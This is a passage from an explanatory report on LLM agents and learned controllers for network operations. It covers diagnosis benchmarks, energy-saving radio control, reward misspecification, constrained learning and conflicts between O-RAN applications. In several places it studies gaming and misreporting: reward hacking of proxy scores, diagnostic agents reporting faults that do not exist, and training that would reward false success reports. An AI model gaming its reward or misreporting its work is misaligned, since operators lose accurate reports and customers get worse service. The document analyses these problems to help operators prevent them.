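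A later test on NIKA shows how much an agent's accuracy depends on the software around the model. In *SADE*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) built an agent that follows an engineer's procedure of gathering evidence layer by layer before committing to an explanation. They scored it on 523 incidents with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed causes and wrongly named ones. SADE scored 0.77 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, scored 0.55 with the same model, and a simple agent with GPT-5 scored 0.40. The procedure therefore accounts for 0.22 of the 0.37 difference between SADE and the GPT-5 agent.

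Every incident in NIKA contains a fault, so an agent that always reports a fault is always right that one exists. FaulT-Bench removes this advantage. Of its 200 scenarios, 80 have a real fault and an accurate user ticket. Another 48 have a real fault, but the ticket blames the wrong device or cause. In the remaining 72, the network is healthy and the user is mistaken.

Misleading tickets about real faults hardly affected the three agents that Tseng and colleagues tested. Real faults leave evidence that contradicts such tickets. The agents' average score was 0.932 with accurate tickets, 0.957 when the ticket blamed the wrong device, and 0.911 when it gave the wrong cause.

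Healthy networks were harder for the agents to diagnose. Claude Code reported a nonexistent fault in 11% of the runs that produced an answer, the simple GPT-5 agent in 16% and SADE in 24%. The agents usually established that the reported symptom was absent, but then kept looking until they found a harmless condition to report as the fault. The library of known faults that helps SADE find real ones also seems to have given it more candidates for false reports.

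The wording of the ticket mattered more than the user's confidence. The researchers rewrote the 72 mistaken tickets in several styles without changing the networks. When a non-technical user confidently blamed a particular component, the false-alarm rate was 16%, about the same as for the original tickets. It rose to 31% when a hesitant user gave no cause, and to 47% when the ticket expressed uncertainty and contained no addresses or device names. Vague tickets are harder because they contain no specific claim for the agent to test and reject.

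An agent with authority to commit changes might respond to a false alarm by "repairing" a network that was working. If 30 of 100 tickets were mistaken and the agent raised a false alarm on 17% of those, the average rate for the original tickets, it would make about five needless changes.

### The same task can have different results

In NetAgentBench, GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of its attempts at the basic task, or nine of 15, starting from the same state each time. (The paper gives 25 repetitions per task, but its total of 75 runs per model over five tasks makes 15 per task.) A single demonstration would have had a 60% chance of making the agent look competent.

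Variation was smaller in FaulT-Bench, where each agent ran all 200 scenarios three times. In 8% of agent-scenario pairs, scores still differed by at least half the scale between runs.

Small changes to a task can also affect an agent's score. In NetConfArena, differences between versions of the same exercise accounted for a median of 57% of the variation in scores, although the versions differed only in details such as addresses and names. Some of this variation may come from randomness in the model's output, which Liu and colleagues could not separate from the effect of the details. In either case, an agent that configures one site correctly may fail at another site with the same design.

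None of these results comes close to the failure rates operators need. Even a perfect score on all 480 tasks would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6% (by the rule of three), and that bound is valid only if five versions of one exercise can be treated as independent trials.

### Saving energy in a simulated radio network

The benchmarks score one task at a time, but a controller has to keep meeting its targets as conditions change. *Agentic AI for Intent-driven Optimization in Cell-free O-RAN* (Shokouhi and Wong, 2026) simulates this kind of control. In a cell-free network, several radio units serve each user together, so the operator can switch some off when traffic is low.

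In their system, an LLM in the non-real-time RIC translates the operator's intent into an objective and minimum data rates. Smaller LLMs in the near-real-time RIC adjust each user's priority and the penalty for missing a user's target. The LLMs guide a separate component, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), that decides which radio units stay on.

In its best result against a greedy algorithm, the system used 41.93% fewer active radio units. The greedy algorithm gives each user the unit with the strongest signal, then adds the next strongest until the user's data rate is high enough. The figure measures active units rather than electricity use, so it leaves out any standby power and the power needed to run the LLMs.

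The only service constraint in this experiment was a minimum data rate of 10 Mbps for every user. The simulation also capped each unit's transmit power but did not check delay, packet loss or availability. The factory could therefore receive 10 Mbps while its commands waited in a queue for more than 20 ms.

In one demonstration, the system temporarily violated a data rate guarantee. The operator had asked it to save energy while guaranteeing one user 50 Mbps. The system switched off several units at step 10, and the user's rate dropped. At step 24, the monitoring agent found that the rate was levelling off below 50 Mbps and had nearby units switched back on, after which the rate recovered to the target.

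It's also unclear how much the LLMs contributed. Shokouhi and Wong compared their system with a version that used the same reinforcement learning but updated priorities and penalties simultaneously with a fixed formula. In that version, the penalties grew before the priorities had settled, and too many units came on. This shows that the two adjustments need coordination, but a simple rule that adjusts priorities first and penalties afterwards might coordinate them just as well. The baselines did not include such a rule.

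### What emulated networks leave out

The five benchmarks cover routers, switches and servers in settings such as data centres, campuses and internet providers. None includes a radio network or anything comparable to a fading radio channel, a moving user or a scheduler that allocates PRBs, so they are only indirect evidence about RAN control.

NIKA's emulated networks also run on ordinary computers, so Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reproduce problems that appear only at high speeds or need specialised hardware. They argue that many faults keep the same causes and symptoms at lower link speeds and traffic volumes. This is plausible for a wrong address or a stopped program, but less so for congestion that lasts a few milliseconds.

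Some benchmarks omit parts of real network operations. NetConfArena uses small networks and leaves out equipment from multiple vendors, procedures for undoing changes, and performance measures such as delay and congestion. Cornetto checks each repaired network only with all links working, so a repair could pass and still fail when a cable breaks. FaulT-Bench uses tickets written by its researchers because real ones are hard to obtain.

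Most of these gaps suggest that live networks are harder, but emulation could also make agents look worse than they are. The benchmarks mostly test general-purpose agents, whereas an operator can give its agent tailored tools and records of past incidents.

### Results from live networks

BiAn, Alibaba Cloud's diagnostic assistant, is an example of a tailored system. According to Wang and colleagues, it correctly identified the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents and got about 16 wrong. That accuracy is much higher than GPT-5's 68.7% on NIKA, although the incidents and the scoring differ. BiAn only advises engineers, so its accuracy does not show what would happen if it could change the network.

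There is little public evidence on how reliable LLM agents are at network tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that BiAn and Confucius, Meta's agent framework, were evaluated in closed settings without public datasets, so outsiders can't check how hard the incidents were. In a review of work up to August 2026, Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for using LLMs to retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for using them to change configurations or run closed loops.

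These sources do not contain enough data to estimate how often LLM agents cause outages. To make that estimate possible, operators would have to publish how many changes their agents made and how many went wrong. They would also need to report the damage, because a success rate counts every failure equally. In 2021, a single routing misconfiguration, with no LLM agent involved, took Meta's services offline for six hours.

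## How can objectives for service quality and energy go wrong?

The benchmarks for configuration and diagnosis compare an agent's work with a known correct result, which day-to-day control doesn't have. The operator has to specify how much service quality matters relative to saving electricity, and if that weighting is wrong, even a controller that optimises perfectly will do harm. Researchers call this *reward misspecification*, a mismatch between the score a controller optimises and the outcome the operator wants.

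### Where the objective enters

An LLM-driven system can receive an objective in three places. The most explicit is the reward of a reinforcement-learning component, which is the number the component receives after each action. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), designers commonly compute this reward as a weighted combination of several KPIs. The weights determine how much delay or packet loss a given energy saving can make up for.

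The objective can also be an intent or prompt for an LLM. Even one that sounds precise can leave gaps that the LLM has to fill. For example, "Use as little electricity as possible and keep the robots' delay under 20 ms" doesn't specify whether the limit applies to every command or to the average, or what may happen to other customers in the cell. In Shokouhi and Wong's cell-free system, an LLM translates the intent into the objective that a reinforcement-learning component optimizes, so the reward will be misspecified if the LLM misreads the intent.

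The third place is the reward used to fine-tune the LLM (train an existing model further for a particular job). Developers can score its outputs with a simulator, a format checker or a second model that predicts engineers' ratings, and train it to produce outputs that score well. If the score counted an agent's own report of success, training would encourage false reports like those in the file-copying experiment. The clearest evidence on this kind of reward comes from outside networking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites an experiment in which optimising too hard for predicted human ratings produced text summaries that people judged to be worse.

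### When a higher score means a worse outcome

*Reward hacking* occurs when optimising an imperfect score leads to poor results by the standard its owners care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this is possible. The imperfect score is called the proxy reward and the owners' standard the true reward. A strategy π (usually called a policy, but unrelated to the A1 policies above) gives the probability of each action in each state of the network. Let J₁(π) be the total proxy reward that π is expected to earn, with later rewards counting for less, and J₂(π) the same total for the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of strategies if the set contains a π and a π′ such that

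J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if some change of strategy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Otherwise the two are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Unhackable proxy rewards are very rare. Suppose an operator has three plans for running a cell at night. The proxy and the true reward both give the best plan a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, but the middle plan scores 0.7 on the proxy and only 0.5 on the true reward. A controller that picks the best plan on 60% of nights and the worst on 40% averages 0.6 on both rewards. Replacing this mixture with the middle plan raises the proxy from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers the true reward from 0.6 to 0.5, so the pair is hackable. Ruling out every such mixture requires the two rewards to give every plan the same score on this scale.

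Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments with finitely many states and actions. If a controller may use any strategy, including random ones, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all strategies identically or one gives every strategy the same score. Considering only strategies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't remove this limit. If the controller chooses from a finite set of strategies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the operator's proxy may not be one.

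One of their examples shows how easily a proxy fails even then. A robot can clean three rooms that matter equally to its owner. A reward for cleaning two of them is unhackable, because a choice of rooms that earns more reward is never worse for the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

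This definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable if some change in strategy would raise the proxy but lower the true reward, even though training might never find that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test that is closer to an operator's concerns. It uses a reference strategy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the strategy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference strategy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this second definition as less strict. An operator could use its existing controller as the reference and ask whether a new controller that maximised its own score would serve customers worse.

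Pan and colleagues tested how often misspecified rewards cause harm in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. They divide the errors into three kinds. A *misweighting* error includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. An *ontological* error measures the wrong quantity for a goal, and a *scope* error measures the right quantity in too few places or for too short a time. Five of the nine misspecified rewards led to strategies with low true reward: one of the four with misweighting errors, three of the four with ontological errors and the only one with a scope error. The sample is too small to say which kind is most dangerous.

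In one simulation, a learned controller drove a car that had to merge onto a busy road. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small models let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the main road didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car made no progress. In four of the nine cases, the true reward fell suddenly as the models grew, which suggests that an operator shouldn't assume a reward that worked with a weaker optimiser is safe for a stronger one.

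### Trading violations for energy

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A controller for a cell receives

reward = energy saved − λ × violation rate,

where energy saved is a fraction of normal consumption, the violation rate is the share of time in which slices miss their targets, and λ is the weight on violations. A new sleep mode saves 0.3 and raises the violation rate from 0.1% to 2%. Staying awake earns −0.001λ and sleeping earns 0.3 − 0.02λ, so sleeping scores higher whenever

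0.3 > 0.019λ, or λ < 15.8 (approximately).

Even with a weight of 10 on service, the controller would choose the sleep mode and make violations 20 times as frequent. The threshold also depends on the available options. It would be about 5.3 for a sleep mode that saved only 0.1 with the same increase in violations.

Stating both terms in money makes λ easier to choose. If the cell's electricity costs €2,000 a year and a full year of violations would cost €100,000, λ should be 50. This works only if the cost is proportional to the violations. A contract might instead impose no penalty up to some threshold and a large one above it.

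Averaging violations across slices can also hide a slice that always fails. If the operator has 50 slices and each misses its target 2% of the time, the mean violation rate is 2%. The mean and the reward are the same if one slice, which could be the factory's, fails all the time and the other 49 never fail.

Published rewards can have similar problems. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks*, simulated a base station with four radio units and four sleep modes, which last from 71 microseconds to 1 second. One of their baseline rewards is

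energy saved − excess packet loss − throughput shortfall,

with a weight of 1 on every term. By this formula, saving 30% of the energy compensates for a rise in packet loss of up to 30 percentage points. The throughput term becomes a bonus when throughput exceeds its minimum, so surplus capacity for some users can cancel out lost packets for others. The researchers set their service limits for each user separately, but all the rewards they tested use averages over groups of users.

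### Raising utilisation without serving more traffic

Energy objectives often use a substitute for energy, such as utilisation. Suppose that

utilisation = PRBs in use / PRBs that the cell is permitted to use.

In another illustrative example, a cell uses 30 PRBs under a cap of 48, so its utilisation is 62.5%. A controller with a target of 70% lowers the cap to 40. Utilisation rises to 75%, which meets the target, but the cell still serves the same traffic with 30 PRBs. Its spare capacity for a sudden burst falls from 18 PRBs to 10, and the change saves energy only if the lower cap lets some equipment power down. Natanzi and Tang point out this property of the utilisation measure in their testbed experiment with two competing agents.

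Dividing by the cell's physical capacity instead would remove this loophole. With 51 PRBs in total, as on that testbed, utilisation would be 58.8% under either cap. But a controller could still raise utilisation by sending the same data less efficiently over more PRBs. Energy per delivered bit is closer to what the operator wants, although a controller could improve it by favouring customers near the mast, who need less power per bit. No such ratio is safe on its own, so the operator also needs service limits for the customers it might disadvantage.

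### What network experiments have documented

*PandORA* (2024) provides the most detailed evidence of how a controller's reward affects the way it divides a real resource. It trained controllers by reinforcement learning, packaged them as 23 xApps and tested them on a radio network emulator. One base station shared 50 PRBs among three slices, one each for mobile broadband, low-rate sensors and time-critical traffic. Each slice had two devices.

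The broadband and sensor slices competed. One xApp gave broadband users the highest median throughput in the comparison, 4.168 Mbps, but delivered only 16 sensor packets per measurement. Another delivered 37 sensor packets, but its median broadband throughput was only 3.636 Mbps. The first xApp's throughput was 15% higher than the second's, but it delivered 57% fewer sensor packets.

The default weights in this experiment were about 72 for broadband throughput and 0.23 for sensor packets. If the reward used the same units as these medians, the first xApp would score about 304 and the second about 270. With a sensor weight of 1.5, which the researchers also tested, the first xApp would still lead, 324 to 317. The order would reverse at a weight of about 1.8. An engineer could hardly guess this from the weights, because their sizes mostly reflect the units of measurement. An earlier study with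 12 xApps, *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), also found competition between slices and concluded that suitable weights can reduce it.

A base station cannot measure the delay between two applications, so for the time-critical slice *PandORA* based the reward on the amount of data waiting in the transmission buffer. A short queue usually means a short delay, but the buffer is also empty if packets were dropped or got stuck before reaching the base station. The median buffer was zero for all the xApps in the comparison, so this figure couldn't distinguish between them. It shows only that the buffer was empty in at least half of the measurements, but the moments that matter to the factory are the rare ones when it is full. *PandORA* does allow rewards based on the largest buffer instead of the average, which would at least expose a single badly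 served user.

Levina and colleagues documented a controller that exploits an average. Their best agent saved the most energy while staying close to the service limits by using a "violation budget", allowing temporary violations in difficult conditions and compensating for them later. The researchers regard this as a strength, and it probably is for video downloads, but it could be a failure for the factory. The agent spent most of its time in the longest sleep mode, in which a radio unit stays off for one second. If every unit near the robots slept at once, the network could miss 50 consecutive 20 ms deadlines.

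These results are milder than the classic cases of reward hacking. In the video game that Pan and colleagues used, some agents found a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level, where it could survive indefinitely. The network controllers did roughly what their scores rewarded, and the harm came from trade-offs that the designers had written into those scores, sometimes without being able to see how large they were.

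### Failures that are still hypothetical

Other failures are plausible in networks, but the experiments above did not demonstrate them. A controller might improve its quality figures by disconnecting users who have poor service. If it switches off a carrier that covers the edge of a cell, some phones there lose their connection and stop reporting measurements, so the average quality for the remaining users rises. Counting only accepted requests has the same flaw, because rejecting difficult traffic then improves the measured quality.

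A controller rewarded for one cell's performance can also push load into neighbouring cells. Pan and colleagues describe a similar problem in road traffic, where a city monitors speeds only on highways and moves the congestion to local streets.

An objective may give very little weight to harm that arrives late. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that comes k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In *PandORA*, some xApps used γ = 0.5 and others 0.99. A penalty ten steps away has 0.1% of its full weight when γ = 0.5 and 90% when γ = 0.99. The reward may also omit some harm altogether. The best agent in the sleep-control simulation also switched modes most often, and its reward did not account for any equipment wear that frequent switching might cause.

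Finally, the targets may be impossible to meet together. Suppose a cell has 50 PRBs and the operator has promised 25 to an ambulance service. A factory normally needs 15, but its radio channel deteriorates and it now needs 30, bringing the total to 55. A controller with a weighted reward will still allocate the PRBs, giving too few to whichever customer's shortfall lowers the score least, and it might not report that the promises conflict. An engineer might instead have asked the factory to slow its robots down.

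### Limits instead of penalties

One remedy is to make the penalty steeper near the limit. *Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning-based O-RAN Slicing* (2023) uses an S-shaped penalty, with the acceptable delay and the point where the penalty begins set for each slice. The controller therefore loses reward before it breaks the limit. But a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* concludes that shaping the reward does not by itself guarantee that a network meets its requirements.

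Constrained reinforcement learning separates the goal from the limits. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The controller looks for the strategy π that will

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected energy saving, J_c the expected violation rate and d the highest rate the operator accepts. The operator no longer has to guess λ and can state the limit directly.

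A common way to solve this problem is to turn the limit back into a price that adjusts itself. The Lagrangian combines both parts:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

The algorithm improves π for the current λ, measures the violation rate and then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Too many violations raise λ, and a rate below the limit lowers it.

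Take the sleep mode from the first example and set d to 1%. Staying awake causes 0.1% violations and sleeping causes 2%, so the controller can sleep for a share p of the time, where

0.1% + 1.9% × p = 1%, or p = 47%.

This saves 0.142 on average, and λ settles around 15.8, the value at which sleeping and staying awake score equally. The solution satisfies the constraint exactly, yet the violation rate is 2%, twice the limit, whenever the cell is asleep. This can happen because the constraint applies to the expected violation rate, so periods with few violations offset periods with many.

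The bad periods can also occur back to back. One per cent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, all of which could fall within a single shift at the factory. The constraint also doesn't hold during learning, because the algorithm has to observe violations before it raises λ. If the targets are impossible to meet together, λ grows indefinitely, which is a useful warning if somebody monitors it.

Operators can tighten the constraint by setting a separate limit for each slice, which rules out the case in which one slice of 50 always fails. Limits over shorter periods, such as a minute instead of a month, stop a controller from using a month's allowed violations all at once. A limit on the 99.9th percentile of delay covers more of the tail than a limit on the mean. Each change makes the problem harder to solve and needs more data, because a controller sees few examples of rare events. None of them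 ensures acceptable service at every moment, which requires checking each action before it takes effect.

Levina and colleagues used a different method, a *reward machine*, to give the controller a memory of past violations. The machine has states numbered from 0 to L. It moves up when service is worse than the limit and down when service is better, and the penalty in state l is l/L. The same traffic can therefore lead to different penalties depending on recent history.

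With more states, the machine can detect smaller violations. It multiplies the excess by L and rounds to the nearest whole number. With L = 10, packet loss that is 4 percentage points above the limit gives 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the machine does not count it. With L = 100, it misses only excesses below half a percentage point. The machine with L = 10 nevertheless produced the more cautious agent, possibly because it also ignored small improvements and so kept the penalty high after a large violation. The machine with L = 100 saved the most energy, but it still enforces the limit only on average.

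### Strict priorities

An operator can rank its objectives instead of setting exchange rates between them. Under a strict (lexicographic) order, the controller compares two actions on the most important objective and uses the next one only if they tie. Natanzi and Tang's arbiter resolves conflicting proposals this way, putting changes that restore an SLA first, then throughput, then efficiency. xTRUCE also orders its requirements by priority.

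With a strict order, no amount of saved energy can justify an SLA violation. In the first example, the controller would reject the sleep mode however much energy it saved, even if violations rose only from 0.1% to 0.101%, and few operators would want that. Designers usually soften the order by treating an objective as satisfied once it reaches a threshold. But if the factory's channel is too poor to meet its target, the controller may keep giving the factory capacity for tiny improvements and never start optimizing energy.

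A ranking also doesn't resolve a conflict between the factory and the ambulance service if both have top priority. Nor does it correct a bad measure, so an efficiency agent that pursues utilisation will still lower the cap whenever the higher objectives permit. But a ranking does make the operator's choice easy to inspect, because an engineer can understand "service before energy" much more easily than a weight of 15.8.

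### Rewards written by LLMs

Some researchers have LLMs design the reward. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of four roles for LLMs in reinforcement learning, along with interpreting the network's state, making decisions and generating data or explanations. According to *Large Language Model (LLM)-enabled Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Network Optimization* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM can either judge each outcome itself or write a program that calculates the reward. The program is easier to check because engineers can read it and test it on past cases before training begins.

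The evidence so far is thin. Zheng and colleagues report an experiment by another team on networks for low-flying aircraft, in which LLM-designed rewards led to up to 6.2% lower energy use than hand-written ones. That best result was for one packet size, and energy use alone doesn't show whether the reward captured everything the operator wanted. It is also hard to define a good hand-written baseline, because another engineer might have written a better reward.

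LLMs could plausibly help designers avoid leaving goals out of a reward. If asked to save energy in a cell that contains a factory, an LLM might include tail delay or users at the cell edge. However, the reward it writes usually still combines several goals into one number, so choosing the weights remains a problem. Zheng and colleagues list misaligned rewards among the drawbacks. A more convincing test would train controllers on LLM-written and human-written rewards and compare them on measures that neither reward contained, including performance for the worst-served slice.

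### Learning the requirement from data

Sometimes the operator doesn't know which measurements correspond to good service. Customers can say that a game was unplayable, but not which pattern of delay caused this. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (Chen, Giustini and colleagues, 2026) infers the requirement from recorded KPIs that users have labelled as good or bad.

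They express it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. A formula combines comparisons such as "delay < 100 ms" with the operators "always" and "eventually", each applied to a time window. For example, a formula can require that delay always stays below 100 ms and that throughput exceeds 50 Mbps at least once in every six time steps. Such a formula can express details that an average hides, and engineers can read it. It also has a robustness score, which is positive if the measurements satisfy the formula and grows with the margin. For "always delay < 100 ms", the score is 100 ms minus the highest measured delay.

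Ordinary learning methods return one formula with no guarantee of accuracy. Chen and colleagues run such a method up to ten times and collect the results in a set, leaving out formulas that are too complex or too similar to earlier ones. Three thresholds control what enters the set and when the search stops. They choose these thresholds with a statistical test on example tasks, each with its own training and validation data.

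The method guarantees, with 95% confidence in the calibration, that the chance of the set for a new task containing no formula with at least 80% accuracy stays below a chosen limit, such as 20%. This assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and that at least one choice of thresholds passes the test. The guarantee doesn't cover the single formula the operator deploys. The method picks that formula by comparing each formula in the set with the others and choosing the one whose lowest agreement is highest.

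On data from a 5G testbed with one phone, the selected formulas classified about 87% of recordings correctly at the 20% risk limit. The ordinary method classified 66% correctly, and a formula picked at random from the set classified 68%. The correct answers were ratings of the connection for video streaming from a speed-test application, so they are themselves a proxy for what viewers experience.

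Using such a formula as an objective is riskier than using it to classify recordings. In a simulated game, the researchers knew that the true requirement was a delay below 100 ms throughout and less than 30 kilobytes of waiting data during the last five of 61 time steps. One learned formula agreed with this requirement on 96.9% of the validation recordings. But it limited delay only in steps 20 to 31, and only to 137 ms, and it allowed up to 55 kilobytes of waiting data from step 25 onwards. A connection with a constant delay of 120 ms and 40 kilobytes of waiting data would satisfy the learned formula but fail the true requirement.

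Such connections were evidently rare in the recordings. A controller rewarded for satisfying the formula could make them common, because its reward would not depend on keeping delay below 137 ms, or on limiting it at all outside those 12 steps. The accuracy guarantee would no longer apply, since the controller would have changed the distribution of the data. An operator could still use the formula as a monitor, but would need new labels from the network running under the new controller before optimising for the formula.

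## Why can agents that work correctly alone disrupt a shared network?

Controllers with well-chosen objectives can still cause harm when they run together. An operator usually runs several, often from different suppliers, and they act on the same cells. Natanzi and Tang point out that O-RAN gives independently installed applications no channel for learning each other's objectives. According to Xia and Hu, the O-RAN specifications do reserve a place in the near-real-time RIC for a conflict-mitigation function.

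### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes those specifications, recognises three types of conflict, described in *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024). In a *direct* conflict, two applications control the same setting, such as the factory's share of PRBs. In an *indirect* conflict, they control different settings, but the operator can observe how those settings affect each other or a common KPI. For example, an rApp might switch off a base station while an xApp adjusts its transmit power. In an *implicit* conflict, the settings also depend on each other, but the operator cannot observe the dependency. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) identifies implicit conflicts from KPI changes that the known relations between settings and KPIs do not predict.

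*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the types by comparing what each application declares about itself.

| Type | Settings the applications change | KPIs they declare | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | overlap | may or may not overlap | two applications set the same slice's PRB share |
| Indirect | do not overlap | overlap, or have a known link | one puts radio units to sleep, another promises throughput |
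| Implicit | do not overlap | do not overlap | both depend on a queue that neither declares |

Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit depends on what the operator knows. An application that saves energy by moving computing work onto fewer servers can lengthen the queues there and delay another customer's traffic. Li and colleagues list this interaction as indirect in one test case and implicit in another. An operator that discovers and records the dependency can look for it next time.

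The intents themselves can also conflict. On a radio testbed, one intent limited a device to about 2 Mbps while another guaranteed it 3 Mbps. No choice of applications can satisfy both, so somebody has to give up one.

### When can two agents share a setting?

A direct conflict isn't always harmful. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, model agents that act only when a KPI leaves an acceptable range. If an agent has a target r and a tolerance δ, it does nothing while the KPI is between r − δ and r + δ. Two agents are compatible if their ranges overlap, which means that

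|r₁ − r₂| ≤ δ₁ + δ₂.

Suppose one agent targets a throughput of 33 Mbps, another targets 23 Mbps to save energy, and each accepts any value within 10 Mbps of its target. Any throughput between 23 and 33 Mbps satisfies them both. With more than two agents, checking that each pair's ranges overlap is enough, because if every pair overlaps, all the ranges share at least one value.

Agents whose acceptable throughput ranges overlap can still fail to reach the overlap. In a simulated cell with tolerances of 10 Mbps, two agents coexisted almost perfectly when their targets were up to 17 Mbps apart. When the targets were 18 to 20 Mbps apart, the ranges still overlapped, but none of the six available PRB allocations produced a throughput inside the overlap.

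Always giving one agent priority can also push throughput further outside the agents' ranges. In a test with 50 devices, throughput was outside those ranges by about 0.2% on average when both agents could act, and by about 4% when only the favoured agent could. The compatibility test covers direct conflicts between agents that stop once they meet their goals, so it would not cover an agent that always tries to use less energy.

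### One agent for delay and one for energy

In the AURA study of September 2026, Natanzi and Tang examined two agents that control different settings in the same cell. The cell has 51 PRBs and two slices, one for delay-sensitive traffic and one for traffic that needs throughput. Each slice has a quota, which is the most PRBs it may use. A cap limits the sum of the quotas. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the base station scales both down in proportion.

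The delay agent adds 2 PRBs to the delay-sensitive slice's quota whenever that slice's delay exceeds 18 ms, and 2 PRBs to the other slice's quota if that slice's throughput falls below 8 Mbps. It reduces the quotas once both targets are comfortably met. The energy agent lowers the cap by 2 PRBs when utilisation is below 72% and raises it by 2 when utilisation is above 92%. Utilisation here is relative to the cap, the flawed measure described earlier.

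The table shows how the two agents can work against each other if, every five seconds, the delay agent raises its quota and the energy agent lowers the cap. The starting values and step sizes come from the study.

| Time | Quotas (delay + throughput slice) | Cap | PRBs available to each slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 22 + 18 = 40 | 48 | 22 and 18 |
| 5 s | 24 + 18 = 42 | 46 | 24 and 18 |
| 10 s | 26 + 18 = 44 | 44 | 26 and 18 |
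| 15 s | 28 + 18 = 46 | 42 | 25.6 and 16.4 |
| 20 s | 30 + 18 = 48 | 40 | 25 and 15 |

For the first ten seconds, both agents meet their goals. After that, the delay agent's nominal quota keeps growing, but its slice loses capacity because the cap is shrinking. Delay rises, so the agent requests an even larger quota. The throughput slice loses a sixth of its capacity, although neither agent had the goal of reducing it.

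Both agents also act on old measurements. Each decides every five seconds, collecting measurements takes about one more second, and a new setting takes about a quarter of a second to reach the base station. Natanzi and Tang put the total loop delay at about seven seconds. An agent can therefore change a setting again before its measurements reflect the first change.

### The limit-cycle proposition

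Natanzi and Tang use two functions to describe how the agents respond to each other. B₁(C) is the smallest quota that keeps delay within its target when the cap is C, and B₂(q) is the largest cap that keeps utilisation at its target when the delay-sensitive slice's quota is q. On a busy cell, a lower cap means that the delay agent needs a larger quota, and a larger quota leads the energy agent to lower the cap. The strength of this feedback is

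g = |B₁′ × B₂′|,

the product of the two slopes at the point where both targets are just met. Suppose that the delay agent wants 1.5 more PRBs for every PRB cut from the cap, and the energy agent cuts the cap by 0.8 for every PRB added to the quota. Then g = 1.2, and a cut of 1 PRB leads to a further cut of 1.2.

The proposition states that the settings will enter a *limit cycle*, a repeating swing that doesn't die out, under these conditions:

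- g is greater than 1 near the point where both targets are met.
- Both agents act every T seconds in fixed steps of δ PRBs.
- They act on measurements with a loop delay τ that is at least as long as T.

The swing is then at least

δ × ⌈τ / T⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This counts the steps that an agent takes before its first one shows up in the measurements. With steps of 2 PRBs, a loop delay of 7 seconds and a decision every 5 seconds, the minimum is 2 × ⌈7/5⌉ = 4 PRBs.

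Natanzi and Tang only sketch the proof, and the sketch seems to have a gap. They argue that the settings can take only finitely many values, so a system with fixed rules must eventually repeat itself, and that it can't come to rest because the operating point is unstable. But instability at one point doesn't stop the system from coming to rest at another. The feedback even pushes it toward such a point, since a smaller cap leads to a larger quota and then to a still smaller cap, until one of them reaches a limit. The conditions make trouble likely, but the sketch doesn't show that it is always a cycle.

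### Three checks before a change

AURA is an arbiter placed between the agents and the base station. The agents send it proposals that declare which settings they would change and by how much. It executes a proposal only if it passes three checks:

1. *Feasibility.* After the change, the quotas must add up to no more than the cap, the cap must not exceed the cell's 51 PRBs, and the delay-sensitive slice must keep a minimum quota.
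2. *Dwell time.* Nothing may have changed the same setting in the last 8 seconds.
3. *Deadband.* The change must be at least 1 PRB.

The arbiter returns a rejected proposal with the reason, and the agent can try again after taking new measurements.

The dwell time removes the overshoot the same way the three-second wait did for the swinging controller described earlier. Because 8 seconds is longer than the loop delay, an agent sees the effect of its last change before it can change the same setting again, whereas 5 seconds would be too short.

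A second proposition is that the arbitrated system settles at a feasible point. The argument is that each accepted change improves the most important target still being missed, without worsening a more important one. The deadband excludes changes with no effect, and there are only finitely many settings, so the improvements must eventually stop. The proposition doesn't guarantee that the final settings are good, and it holds only if traffic stays steady for long enough.

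The dwell time also applies to each setting separately, so the energy agent can lower the cap one second after the quota has grown, before its measurements show the larger quota. The feasibility check stops the cap from falling below the sum of the quotas, but the energy agent has still acted on old information.

### What the experiment found

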